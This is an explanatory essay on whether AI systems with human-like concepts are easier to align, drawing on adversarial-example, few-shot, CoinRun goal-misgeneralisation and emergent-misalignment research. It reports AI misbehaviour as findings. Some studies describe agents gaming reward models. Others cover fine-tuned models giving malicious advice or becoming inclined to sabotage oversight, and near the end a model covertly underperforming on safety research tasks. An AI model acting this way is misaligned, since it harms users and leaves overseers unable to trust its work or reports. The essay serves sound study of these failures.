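# Whether Inductive Biases Can Make Alignment Easier: Human-like Concepts and Adversarial Examples

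## The argument and the terms it uses

Alignment researchers try to get AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend. One idea is that this would be easier if AI systems sorted the world into the same concepts that people use. A robot told to keep people safe, for example, needs an internal category that picks out people. Modern systems learn most such categories in training rather than from written definitions, so the robot's category may differ from ours. If it covers standing adults but misses a child under a blanket, the robot could run the child over while still protecting everyone it classifies as a person.

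A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, illustrates what can happen when a system lacks a category. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Fortune's (2019) report on the investigation, and the software first labelled her a vehicle, then changed the label several times. The investigators wrote that the system "never classified her as a pedestrian" because she was not at a crosswalk (quoted in Streetsblog SF, 2019). *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) lists the crash among cases where a machine and its makers share a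 word but not the concept behind it. However, the system's design made no provision for jaywalkers, so part of the gap was an engineering decision rather than something the software had learned.

### Networks, agents and alignment

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A photograph, for example, enters the network as a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it gets from the previous layer, then applies a simple non-linear step. The last layer outputs an answer, such as a probability for each possible label. To train the network, engineers run it on examples whose right answers they know and compute a number called the loss, which is large when the network's answers are wrong. The training program uses calculus to find the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, then moves each weight a small step in the direction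 that reduces the loss. A weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the step size. This process is called gradient descent, and after enough repetitions it turns random weights into a network that answers well. The loss depends only on the outputs for the training examples, so it doesn't directly constrain how the network produces those outputs or what it would output for an input unlike any of those examples.

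A neural network converts each input into lists of numbers before it produces an output. Researchers call each of these lists an internal representation of the input.

A classifier gives one label to one input, while an agent acts repeatedly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that receives an observation at each time step (say, a camera image) and takes an action (say, a motor movement). Its policy is the rule that maps everything it has observed and done so far to probabilities for the next action. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, a reward function scores the agent as it acts, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. An important difference from a classifier is that an agent's actions help determine which inputs it receives next, whereas a classifier's labels don't affect which photographs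 people give it.

Leike and colleagues consider the alignment problem solved for an agent when it behaves in accordance with the user's intentions. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) worry in particular about networks that come to represent goals internally that conflict with human interests. A network can only represent a goal using the concepts it has. If its concept of people covers a slightly different category, a goal of keeping people safe will apply to that category instead.

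Some researchers also use "alignment" to mean similarity between representations, a separate property called representational alignment. They measure it by comparing which items a network represents as similar with which items people judge similar. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) treats human-like representations as helpful for learning from few examples, but it also notes that many models with low scores on such measures classify images well. A network can evidently do a human task without organising the material as people do.

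### Concepts and three grades of agreement

In this argument, a concept is a learned way of sorting things that the learner can use in prediction or choice. High-level concepts are about objects, agents, situations or values (person, harm, fairness) rather than pixels or other raw input. The extension of a concept is the set of all inputs to which the learner applies it. This includes inputs that never occur naturally, because two different concepts can agree on every input that does. In an old example from philosophy, "has a heart" and "has kidneys" pick out the same actual animals. Only an invented animal with one organ but not the other would show which concept somebody was using.

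For an image classifier, the extension of a concept is easy to write down. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, treat a network's concept of a class c as the set of images x for which p(c | x) > p₀, where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to the label c and p₀ is a confidence threshold, usually 0.9. An image here can be any combination of pixel values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and most points in that space look like static.

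Nobody can write down the human extension in the same way, and people do not fully agree on it. Rane and colleagues give love and democracy as examples of concepts that speakers of the same language understand differently, though they can discuss the differences. A realistic target is therefore a match about as close as the one between two people who understand each other. How well a network matches depends heavily on which inputs one tests, and three grades of match need separate names.

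- Agreement on natural inputs: the network and people give the same answers on ordinary photographs, sentences or scenes. Ordinary test accuracy measures this.
- Agreement on altered inputs: the answers still match after somebody changes a natural input slightly in order to cause an error. The largest change allowed is the perturbation budget, ε. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest known attack within that budget.
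- Agreement under search: somebody starts from anywhere, looks for inputs that the network places firmly in the category, and finds that people would place them there too.

A single network can classify natural images very well and fail completely on others. Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane. It classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly. When an attacker could shift each colour value by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range, its accuracy under attack, called robust accuracy, was 0%. They also generated images by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels, with the network's weights fixed, to raise the probability of a chosen class until the network's confidence passed 90%. The resulting images still look like noise to a person, but the network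 classifies them as the chosen class, such as cat.

Which of these results matter depends on how the system is used. A program that sorts holiday pictures will mostly receive natural inputs. A filter for banned content also receives uploads that people have deliberately altered, and an agent that makes plans has to handle whatever situations its plans bring about. Even on natural inputs, a system may agree with people only because of which examples were tested. Rane and colleagues cite a system that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow in the background. Such a system can score perfectly on a test set in which every wolf stands in snow.

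### The four premises

The case for using inductive bias to make alignment easier has four premises. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner learn one rule rather than others that fit its training data equally well.

1. An agent that has human high-level concepts is easier to align than one that lacks them.
2. Data alone do not fix which concepts an agent learns, so its inductive bias matters.
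3. Some inductive bias that engineers can actually build in yields human concepts.
4. The match with human concepts holds when the agent acts on those concepts and optimises for them.

Leike and colleagues, most of them then at the AI laboratory DeepMind, make much of this argument in two short paragraphs. In the first, they suggest that agents that are effective at broad real-world tasks might have to learn concepts close to human intentions, such as cooperation, fairness and theory of mind (the understanding that others have beliefs and wants). People could then use these concepts to explain what they want, with far less effort than teaching everything from scratch. In the second, they caution that agents without human inductive biases may solve tasks in surprising or undesirable ways, and that a lot of labelled data may not fix this.

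*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) supports the first premise with an intuitive example. An observer sees someone standing in a bike lane. If the observer assumes that the person knows what a bike lane is, the person seems to want to get hit by a bicycle. A machine that infers people's values from their behaviour will make the same kind of mistake if it ignores the concepts they act on. Strictly, though, this shows only that the machine needs a model of human concepts, not that it must sort the world by them itself. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* goes further in questioning whether AI must be human-like. It suggests that if the decent behaviour of current systems already comes from a tangle of alien drives, more powerful systems with similar drives might behave as well or better.

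The second premise is the least controversial. In the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's classic illustration, which Rane and colleagues retell, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a rabbit at one moment of its existence, or an undetached part of a rabbit, and everything the linguist observes fits all of these. Children still settle on the whole animal, and the pointing alone cannot explain why. However, a learner's bias may be a bad one. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) draws on a theory in which learning sometimes favours a simpler, less accurate model over a complex, accurate one, and warns that human values are complex enough that a system could learn simple and dangerous substitutes for them. If the second premise were false, the right data would be enough to instil human concepts, but no choice of bias would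 help where the data favoured other concepts.

Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misjudges them while people see no relevant change, bear on the third and fourth premises. Szegedy and colleagues first reported them in neural networks in 2013. They count against the third premise insofar as they show that ordinary networks have different biases from people. A network learns a category with different boundaries than a person would from the same photographs of cats. This is evidence about the biases engineers have tried, and it does not rule out that another bias would work.

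The fourth premise is more vulnerable, because optimising for a concept means searching for inputs that fit it. In the approach that Leike and colleagues favour, a second network, the reward model, learns from human feedback to score the agent's behaviour. They point out that the agent might find adversarial inputs to that model and collect reward for things nobody wanted. This would be harder for the agent than for a researcher attacking a classifier, since the agent cannot set the pixels directly and has to bring about the misleading observations by acting in its environment. Still, test accuracy on natural inputs is very weak evidence about this danger. The fourth premise needs something closer to agreement between the learned concept and the human one even on inputs found by search, at least in the situations the agent can reach.

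### Where the argument came from

In 2015 Kaj Sotala, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, proposed that AI systems might form their concepts by the rules the brain uses. In the abstract of his workshop paper, *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, which MIRI published, he wrote that an autonomous system may have to base its behaviour on notions such as well-being and rights, which nobody can define explicitly and formally. Sotala reviewed evidence that the human brain generates its concepts with a relatively limited set of rules and mechanisms. If it does, engineers might build systems that use similar criteria and end up with similar concepts. The main obstacles he named are that human thought depends on having a body and carries vestiges of its evolution, that concepts are partly social, and that somebody has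 to find a way to compare a concept in a brain with one in a machine.

In *Concept Safety*, an April 2015 post on the discussion site LessWrong, Sotala (2015) considered a related possibility. There may be a best way to organise the data for a given task and kind of data, and quite different learners would then tend towards it. His evidence came from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Training on simple language tasks produces embeddings in which the step from "man" to "woman" also leads, roughly, from "king" to "queen", although nobody designed them to do that. Sotala acknowledged the objection that such systems learn from human language and so pick up human structure second-hand. He suggested testing the idea more directly by recording a person's brain activity and an AI's internal activity for the same concepts, plotting both in one shared space, and checking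 whether the two arrangements have similar shapes.

A commenter replied that convergence follows from optimality alone. Sotala answered that it also requires the same organisation to be best for both living cells and digital computers, and the brain to have evolved close to that organisation. He doubted that the brain had done so for evolutionarily recent tasks such as abstract mathematics.

The *Concept Safety* series continues with a post on "alien concepts", about what happens when an AI starts with human concepts and then outgrows them. Suppose the AI has learned to stay inside a rectangle drawn on a flat plane, and then discovers that space has a third dimension. The old rule doesn't settle whether the walls go up forever or whether the AI may leave over the top. Courts faced a similar puzzle when aeroplanes began to cross land whose owners supposedly held everything above it. This problem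 threatens the fourth premise through further learning alone, without an attacker or a search. Stuart Armstrong later worked on it under the name "concept extrapolation", the subject of episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022).

Sotala also had a grant project on the subject, "Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning". Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, gives the recommended amount as $20,000. The plan combined a literature review with experiments using existing deep learning methods to try to learn "moral concepts", the concepts through which people define moral values. The project would also investigate how far reinforcement learning shapes human concepts and values.

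Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, had a similar hope for different reasons. In an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he predicted that AI systems would become easier to interpret as they grew more powerful, because they would probably use features that people also use. A system that only has to predict within a narrow range of data can exploit many features that people ignore, but those features are of little use on a wider range. Shah expected systems to keep using ideas such as agency, deception and three-dimensional space, because these are useful for modelling the world at almost any level of ability. Sotala thought of copying the brain's rules, whereas Shah relied mostly on broad training and was sceptical that evolution had built much into the human mind.

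Shah called this point "a lot sketchier" than his main reason for optimism, said part of it was raw intuition, and thought that AI systems would eventually move beyond human features. He also said the implications for safety were not totally clear. One reason, given in a reply in the discussion under Bergal's summary of the interview, is that many systems that deceive nobody will have a concept of deception because it is useful, so finding that concept inside a network does not show whether the network aims to deceive.

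## What human concepts would buy, and what they would not

Suppose a family wants a household robot to sound a warning whenever a child is near something hot. If the robot already sorts what it sees into "child", "hot object" and 98 other familiar categories, the family only has to teach it which two matter. If it has only raw sensor readings, the family has to teach it both categories as well as the rule. Having less to teach is the simplest reason to believe the first premise, that human concepts make an agent easier to align.

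### Counting the examples

There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 ways to choose two concepts out of 100. Identifying one pair takes log₂ 4,950, or about 12.3 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Each labelled example ("warn" or "don't warn") gives at most one bit, so even a perfect teacher needs 13 examples to guarantee conveying any given pair. A good first example would be a scene containing 71 of the 100 things. Those 71 things form 2,485 of the 4,950 pairs, so either label rules out about half of the candidates.

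Real examples don't arrive so conveniently. If they come at random and the robot drops every pair that gets one wrong, a pair that is wrong in more than 5% of scenes has a probability below 0.95ⁿ of remaining after n examples. There are fewer than 4,950 such pairs, so the chance that any of them remains is below 4,950 × 0.95ⁿ, which falls under 5% at n = 225. After 225 random examples, the family can be 95% confident that the robot's rule is right in at least 95% of scenes like those.

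Now suppose a robot describes each scene only by 20 raw yes-or-no features, such as whether each of 20 image patches is bright, and the rule we want could be any table that assigns an answer to every combination of features. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, each with an independent entry, so specifying the table takes over a million bits. The same 225 examples would fill in about 0.02% of the table, and the robot would have to guess the rest.

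The figure of a million exaggerates the saving, because no practical learner treats every entry as independent. Neural networks tend to give similar answers to similar inputs, and this inductive bias means they need far fewer examples than a blank table would. The figure of 12 bits is also optimistic, since many rules that people care about involve more than two concepts, but a rule that joins ten of the 100 concepts still takes only about 44 bits.

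A slightly wrong concept is a more serious problem. If the robot's concept of "child" excludes a child under a blanket, every candidate rule that uses "child" has the same gap. If such scenes are rare, 225 random examples will probably not reveal it. The calculation gives the number of examples needed to choose among concepts, assuming they are the right ones.

### Partial matches

Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University worked out what happens to this saving when two parties' concepts match only partly. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, they imagine a teacher who sees a new object and a student who has to place it among objects that both already know. The teacher can only answer questions such as "is the new object closer to the cup than to the chair?" If the student's own arrangement of objects disagrees with the teacher's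 on a fraction ε of such questions, the teacher's answers are like a message in which a fraction ε of the bits have flipped. Information theory gives the worth of each answer, in bits, as

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

With full agreement (ε = 0), each answer carries one bit. At ε = 0.1 it carries 0.53 bits, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers. At ε = 0.5 the answers carry no information. At ε = 0.9 each carries 0.53 bits again, because a student who disagrees nearly every time can reverse what the teacher says. The formula therefore predicts a U-shape, in which students with very similar or very dissimilar representations learn quickly and those in the middle learn slowly.

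Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image classifiers with people, using over 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 participants. Each classifier learned new categories from between 1 and 80 examples per category. The classifiers that most closely matched people's judgements learned best, and those that matched them least did better than those in the middle. The pattern was similar on unaltered photographs that fool most classifiers. By one measure of similarity to people, the five most human-like models classified 59.9% of the photographs correctly, the five nearest the average 10.3%, and the five least human-like 30.9%.

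The theory fits the data less closely than the shared U-shape suggests. In the formula, the low point comes where the student agrees with the teacher no more often than chance, whereas Sucholutsky and Griffiths centred their curve on the average model. They also compared existing models instead of changing one model's representations, so other differences between the models could explain part of the result. Similarity to people accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from a single example. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the images on which people had judged similarity. The BEiT family of models had very low similarity to people and still learned well from few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that a close match with people is often sufficient for learning from few examples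 but not necessary, which only partly supports the first premise. An agent with alien concepts may also learn quickly, though people would find it harder to predict what it had learned.

### Human values from human-like similarities

Values such as honesty and fairness are very different from objects such as cups. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths ran a similar test on values in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023). They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or asking a police officer for directions. Twenty people rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty, fairness and popularity. Another 200 people judged how similar the actions were to one another. The researchers also collected similarity scores for the same actions from 20 language models.

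The learner was a simple program that predicted an action's score from the scores of similar actions. After a low score for stealing candy, for example, it would predict low scores for other kinds of theft if its similarity table listed them as similar. Each version of the program used a fixed table from one language model. At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose from ten randomly selected actions and received a noisy version of the human rating for its choice. It practised on 25 of the actions and then chose among the other 25 with no further feedback.

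Programs with more human-like tables generally chose better among the unfamiliar actions. The rank correlation between a table's similarity to people's and the average score was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. But more human-like tables brought no significant benefit on a scale of how difficult each action is. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because people differ so much in what they find difficult.

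In a control experiment, the researchers built a table that treated two actions as similar if their descriptions had similar lengths. While practising on morality, a program using this table chose bad actions (those rated below 50) 594 times in 1,000 steps, compared with 38 times for a program using people's similarity judgments. When the researchers rewarded choosing long descriptions, the program using the length table did better during practice. Human-like similarities therefore helped with learning human values because people value actions similarly when they see them as similar, but they did not help with learning in general.

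The experiment is small, with 50 actions on the theme of justice and only English-speaking internet users in the United States as raters. Stronger systems also had little room to improve on the task. When nine large language models were asked to choose actions directly, they made almost no immoral choices, and the correlation with human-like similarity fell to 0.1. More importantly for the first premise, the program always used its predicted scores to choose what to do. Its designers had built in the motivation, so it only had to learn what the raters valued.

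### Working out what somebody wants

In those experiments people scored the learner directly. Rane and colleagues, who gave the bike-lane example, instead analyse mathematically what happens when a machine has to infer what people want by watching them. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the reward function that best explains a person's behaviour. The standard version assumes that the person understands how the world works and plans accordingly.

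In their main example, a woman called Alice wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. The standard method infers that she likes the restaurant better. In their version, Rane and colleagues calculate how probable her route is under each combination of what she might want and how she might picture the streets.

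They also derive a limit on how much reward the standard method can lose compared with theirs:

γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² × d.

Here R_max is the largest reward available in one step, and d is the largest difference between an action's real effects and the effects the person expects. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, with values near 1 giving the distant future more weight. At γ = 0.9, γ/(1 − γ)² is 90, and at γ = 0.99 it is 9,900. A small misunderstanding can therefore cause a large loss over a long plan, although the formula gives the worst case, not the typical one.

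In simulated mazes, the standard method was confidently wrong in the case that resembled Alice's, whereas the joint method got it right. Rane and colleagues then showed the same routes to 100 people. In the hard case, 70% correctly inferred which goal the walker preferred, and in the other three cases at least 98% did. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and 0.757 with the standard method's, but each correlation rests on only four cases. The joint method also relied on the researchers specifying in advance which feature of the maze a person might miss. Outside a maze, people can misunderstand far too many things to list by hand.

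The joint method only had to model Alice's mistaken picture of the streets, not share it. Understanding a mistake is also enough in an example from the later *Concept Alignment* paper. Young children think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after seeing the same amount poured into both. Rane and colleagues point out that an adult and a child may therefore struggle to agree on a fair division. But an adult who understands the child's mistake can pour the juice into two identical glasses, which will satisfy both of them. Shared concepts would help more with instructions, because without them people would have to check whether each word was understood differently.

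### Alignment by default

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) is the best-known attempt to turn these advantages into a complete route to an aligned system. Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, asked whether AI might end up aligned if people kept doing ordinary deep learning, and he put the probability at roughly 10%.

His argument begins with a system trained only to predict. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest contains everything there is to know about the trees, but it has no simple part that stands for "tree", so somebody would still have to work out which arrangements of molecules count as one. In the same way, a simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, but predictive power alone would not provide a way to point to them.

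Real networks seem to do better than the simulation. Many have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few neurons, that responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a compact summary that many different learners would come to use. He thinks "human" is one too, and that human values are part of the information it summarises. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple internal representation of human values.

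The next step is to train a system on data about what people want, while giving it access to the predictor. Such data always records a proxy. If raters score a chatbot's answers, for instance, the data records which answers they approved of, and raters sometimes approve of a confident mistake. Wentworth hopes the data will be too noisy to reveal exactly how the raters go wrong, so that the system can score well by using the representation of human values it already has. If the data is more precise, the system will do better by modelling the raters, mistakes included. The data must still be good enough to pick out human values, and Wentworth acknowledged that data meeting both conditions may not exist. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of working, assuming that the first step succeeds.

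Multiplying the two estimates gives 7–14%, consistent with his overall figure. He put the chance of long-term success at perhaps half that, because the first aligned system would also have to help align its successors. These numbers are one person's guesses from 2020. They reflect much more doubt about whether training will use the representation of human values than about whether the representation will exist.

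The counting argument helps to explain why. An agent's vocabulary can include "what a rater would approve of" as well as "what is good for people", and singling out the first takes no more bits than singling out the second. A rich stock of human concepts therefore makes many wrong goals easy to learn, along with the right one. A nearly right proxy may do little harm until a capable system searches hard for ways to score well on it. Trial and error may not help either. Wentworth's main worry was that people would keep whichever systems appeared to behave well, and so select for the appearance of good behavior.

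### Having a concept and acting on it

The main objection to the first premise is that an agent may understand a human concept well and still pursue something else. A con artist, for example, has to understand trust. Researchers have produced small examples of the underlying problem in game-playing agents.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In a later version of the experiment,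 reported in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of altered levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, so the standard agent may have collected most of its coins only because they happened to be in its path.

This agent may never have learned to recognise coins, since nothing in training required it to, so the experiment doesn't show that it knew what a coin was and didn't care. Another of Langosco and colleagues' games comes closer to showing this. In it, an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The agent could evidently deal with chests, since it opened them, but it prioritised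 collecting keys.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the two parts of the CoinRun agent, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward, had learned different proxies. Inferring the agent's goal from the part that estimated future reward could therefore lead to wrong predictions of its actions.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level and then collected coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* also reports on an agent that used an algorithm for concept extrapolation, the problem Stuart Armstrong worked on. This agent kept learning in the altered levels without rewards, and it turned back for coins where the standard agent got stuck. These remedies are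 encouraging, but in a game with one coin it is easy to see which two goals the training has failed to separate. Designers of a general-purpose assistant would have to notice many such pairs.

### How fine-tuning changes a language model

The game-playing agents started with no concepts, but a language model first learns to predict a huge amount of human text, which is called pre-training. Its developers then fine-tune it by training it on a smaller set of examples to shape its behaviour. If fine-tuning draws on concepts the model already has, its effects should spread in ways that people recognise. Some of the best evidence that this happens comes from models whose fine-tuning went wrong.

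Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then tested how general it was in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Every set of incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, and the correct ones didn't. A model trained on incorrect answers about car maintenance, for example, suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

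To see what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of components, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million components, they took the 1,000 that had become most active after fine-tuning, tested each by artificially strengthening it, and selected ten that strongly affected misalignment. They labelled the most influential one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. Some reasoning models (models that write out their thinking before they answer) also mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

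This looks like an instance of the counting argument. Bad car advice and bank robbery have little in common, but both fit the human idea of a bad character. A model that already has this idea needs little information to adopt that character. Wang and colleagues got a similar effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer and no examples of bad answers to copy. They took this as a sign that misalignment is easy to specify. Reversing it also took little data, since about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. The effect has limits. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but they didn't become malicious in general.

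Later work suggests that the bad characters come from pre-training text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found components for deception, sarcasm and manipulation in four openly available models. Strengthening a single component made as many as 62% of answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for the text most closely connected with these components, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

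In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the relevant structure exists before harmful fine-tuning. He gave a single 14-billion-parameter model the same answers to read twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the same speaker as cautious. Any difference in the model's internal activity therefore had to come from how it represented the speaker. These differences were similar across four unrelated subject areas. Removing this shared pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared pattern to the original model caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

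Two of Nadaf's other results are reasons for caution. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour fine-tuning was meant to teach, so the fall to zero partly reflects a failure to learn. Nadaf also compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material for a security course. In the original study, this framing largely prevented misalignment, which suggested that the model responds to the author's intentions. In Nadaf's model, the security-course version produced slightly more misaligned answers than the plain insecure code (4.5–8.0% against 1.8–5.2%), although the first training step showed a small difference in the expected direction.

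All of these studies concern bad behaviour, but developers also need to know what happens when they teach a model something good. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its models should behave. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, using two methods. They tested each trained model on scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, 11,188 in all. For each pair of values, they calculated how far training on the first had moved the model towards the second. If a model acted on honesty in 60% of the relevant scenarios before it was trained on fairness and 80% afterwards, it closed half of the gap to 100% and scored 0.5.

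To predict these effects before training, they first compared written descriptions of the values, using a program that measures how similar two texts are. These predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the real effects. The best methods compared the model's internal activity when it applied each value to a situation, and reached 0.45. No method of this kind could have scored much above 0.89, because training on one value can affect a second more than training on the second affects the first.

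This result gives the first premise mixed support. Training on one value affects others in a partly predictable way, and the pattern of similarities between values was much the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. When Liu and colleagues sorted a larger list of 266 values by how models represent them internally, they got four groups that make sense to a human reader: care for the user, rigour, the welfare of society, and integrity. But a developer who relied on the wording of two values to guess whether training on one would also strengthen the other would do little better than chance. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. People might still predict such effects better than the text-comparison program did, but the study didn't test this.

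OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*). The gap fell to 0.75 percentage points when OpenAI excluded every sample in which the model's written reasoning showed even a brief ethical doubt, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The model's apparent moral concepts thus went along with quietly doing less work, when OpenAI wanted it either to help or to refuse openly.

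## Inductive bias: why data alone do not fix a concept

Suppose somebody trains a classifier on pictures of red circles, labelled class A, and blue squares, labelled class B. The classifier soon gets all of them right, but it could be sorting by colour or by shape. It will put a red square in class A if it sorts by colour and in class B if it sorts by shape. A million more red circles and blue squares would not determine which rule it learns. The second premise, that data alone do not fix which concepts an agent learns, rests on cases like this.

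If only colour and shape can vary, there are four possible pictures, and the training data give labels for two of them. Four rules fit those labels perfectly.

| Rule for class A | Red circle (seen) | Blue square (seen) | Red square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | A | B | A | B |
| Circle | A | B | B | A |
| Red and a circle | A | B | B | B |
| Red or a circle | A | B | A | A |

A learner's inductive bias determines which of these rules it learns. One exact description of the bias is a prior, P(f), the probability the learner gives each function f before seeing any data. After seeing data D, its probability for f is proportional to P(D | f) · P(f). All four rules predict the training labels with certainty, so P(D | f) is 1 for each of them and the data don't change their relative probabilities. If the colour rule starts twice as probable as the shape rule, it is still twice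 as probable after any number of red circles and blue squares.

Most neural networks don't calculate probabilities for functions, so their bias is easier to describe as a ranking of functions, where training tends to arrive at the highest-ranked one that fits the data. The introductory AI safety site AISafety.info illustrates this with someone who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines to predict the future. The estimates may be good between the points, but the forecast beyond them falls forever, whereas real energy levels go up and down. More data within those few days wouldn't help, because this method can't learn a pattern that repeats indefinitely.

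An engineer can also set a bias without noticing. Suppose a simple program records colour as +c for red and −c for blue, and shape as +s for a circle and −s for a square. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and answers A if the total is positive. The weights start at zero. Under gradient descent, both kinds of training picture push the weights in the same direction, so they become kc and ks for some positive number k. The total for a red square is then

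kc · c − ks · s = k(c² − s²).

The program sorts by colour if c is larger than s, and by shape if s is larger. An engineer who happened to record colour as ±2 and shape as ±1 would get a colour classifier. Swapping the two scales would produce a shape classifier from the same pictures.

### Goodman's riddle and the no-free-lunch theorem

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the best-known version of this problem in 1955. He invented the word "grue" for anything that people examine before a certain future date and find green, and for anything blue that they don't examine before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the two claims imply different colors for emeralds that people first examine after the date.

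Goodman pointed out that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition needs a date, since somebody who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Which word is simpler depends on the language one starts with. He argued that people rely on "green" because they have often used it successfully in past predictions, which is a fact about people rather than emeralds. A network has no such history of using words, but the way engineers encode its inputs and arrange its layers similarly favors some concepts over others, as the two scales did in the program above.

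This ambiguity may be harmless in practice. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) discusses a related puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but where most small black dots are flies, snapping at black dots feeds it just as well, so natural selection can't determine which one the frog is aiming at. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise fact about this. In their view, evolution and network training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

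This is reasonable as long as those situations stay similar. A commenter under the essay cited human birth rates, which had fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea, as behaviour that evolution would hardly have selected for. Belrose replied that the modern world was not a relevant scenario for evolution. Designers of AI can't ignore the future as easily, since they have to live with what their systems do in it.

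The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, states this problem formally. In the table above, two of the four rules put the red square in A and two put it in B, so if all four are equally likely to be true, any guess has a 50% chance of being right. The theorem extends this to any finite set of inputs. If every possible assignment of labels to inputs is equally likely, all learners have the same expected accuracy on inputs they haven't seen, which is 50% when there are two labels.

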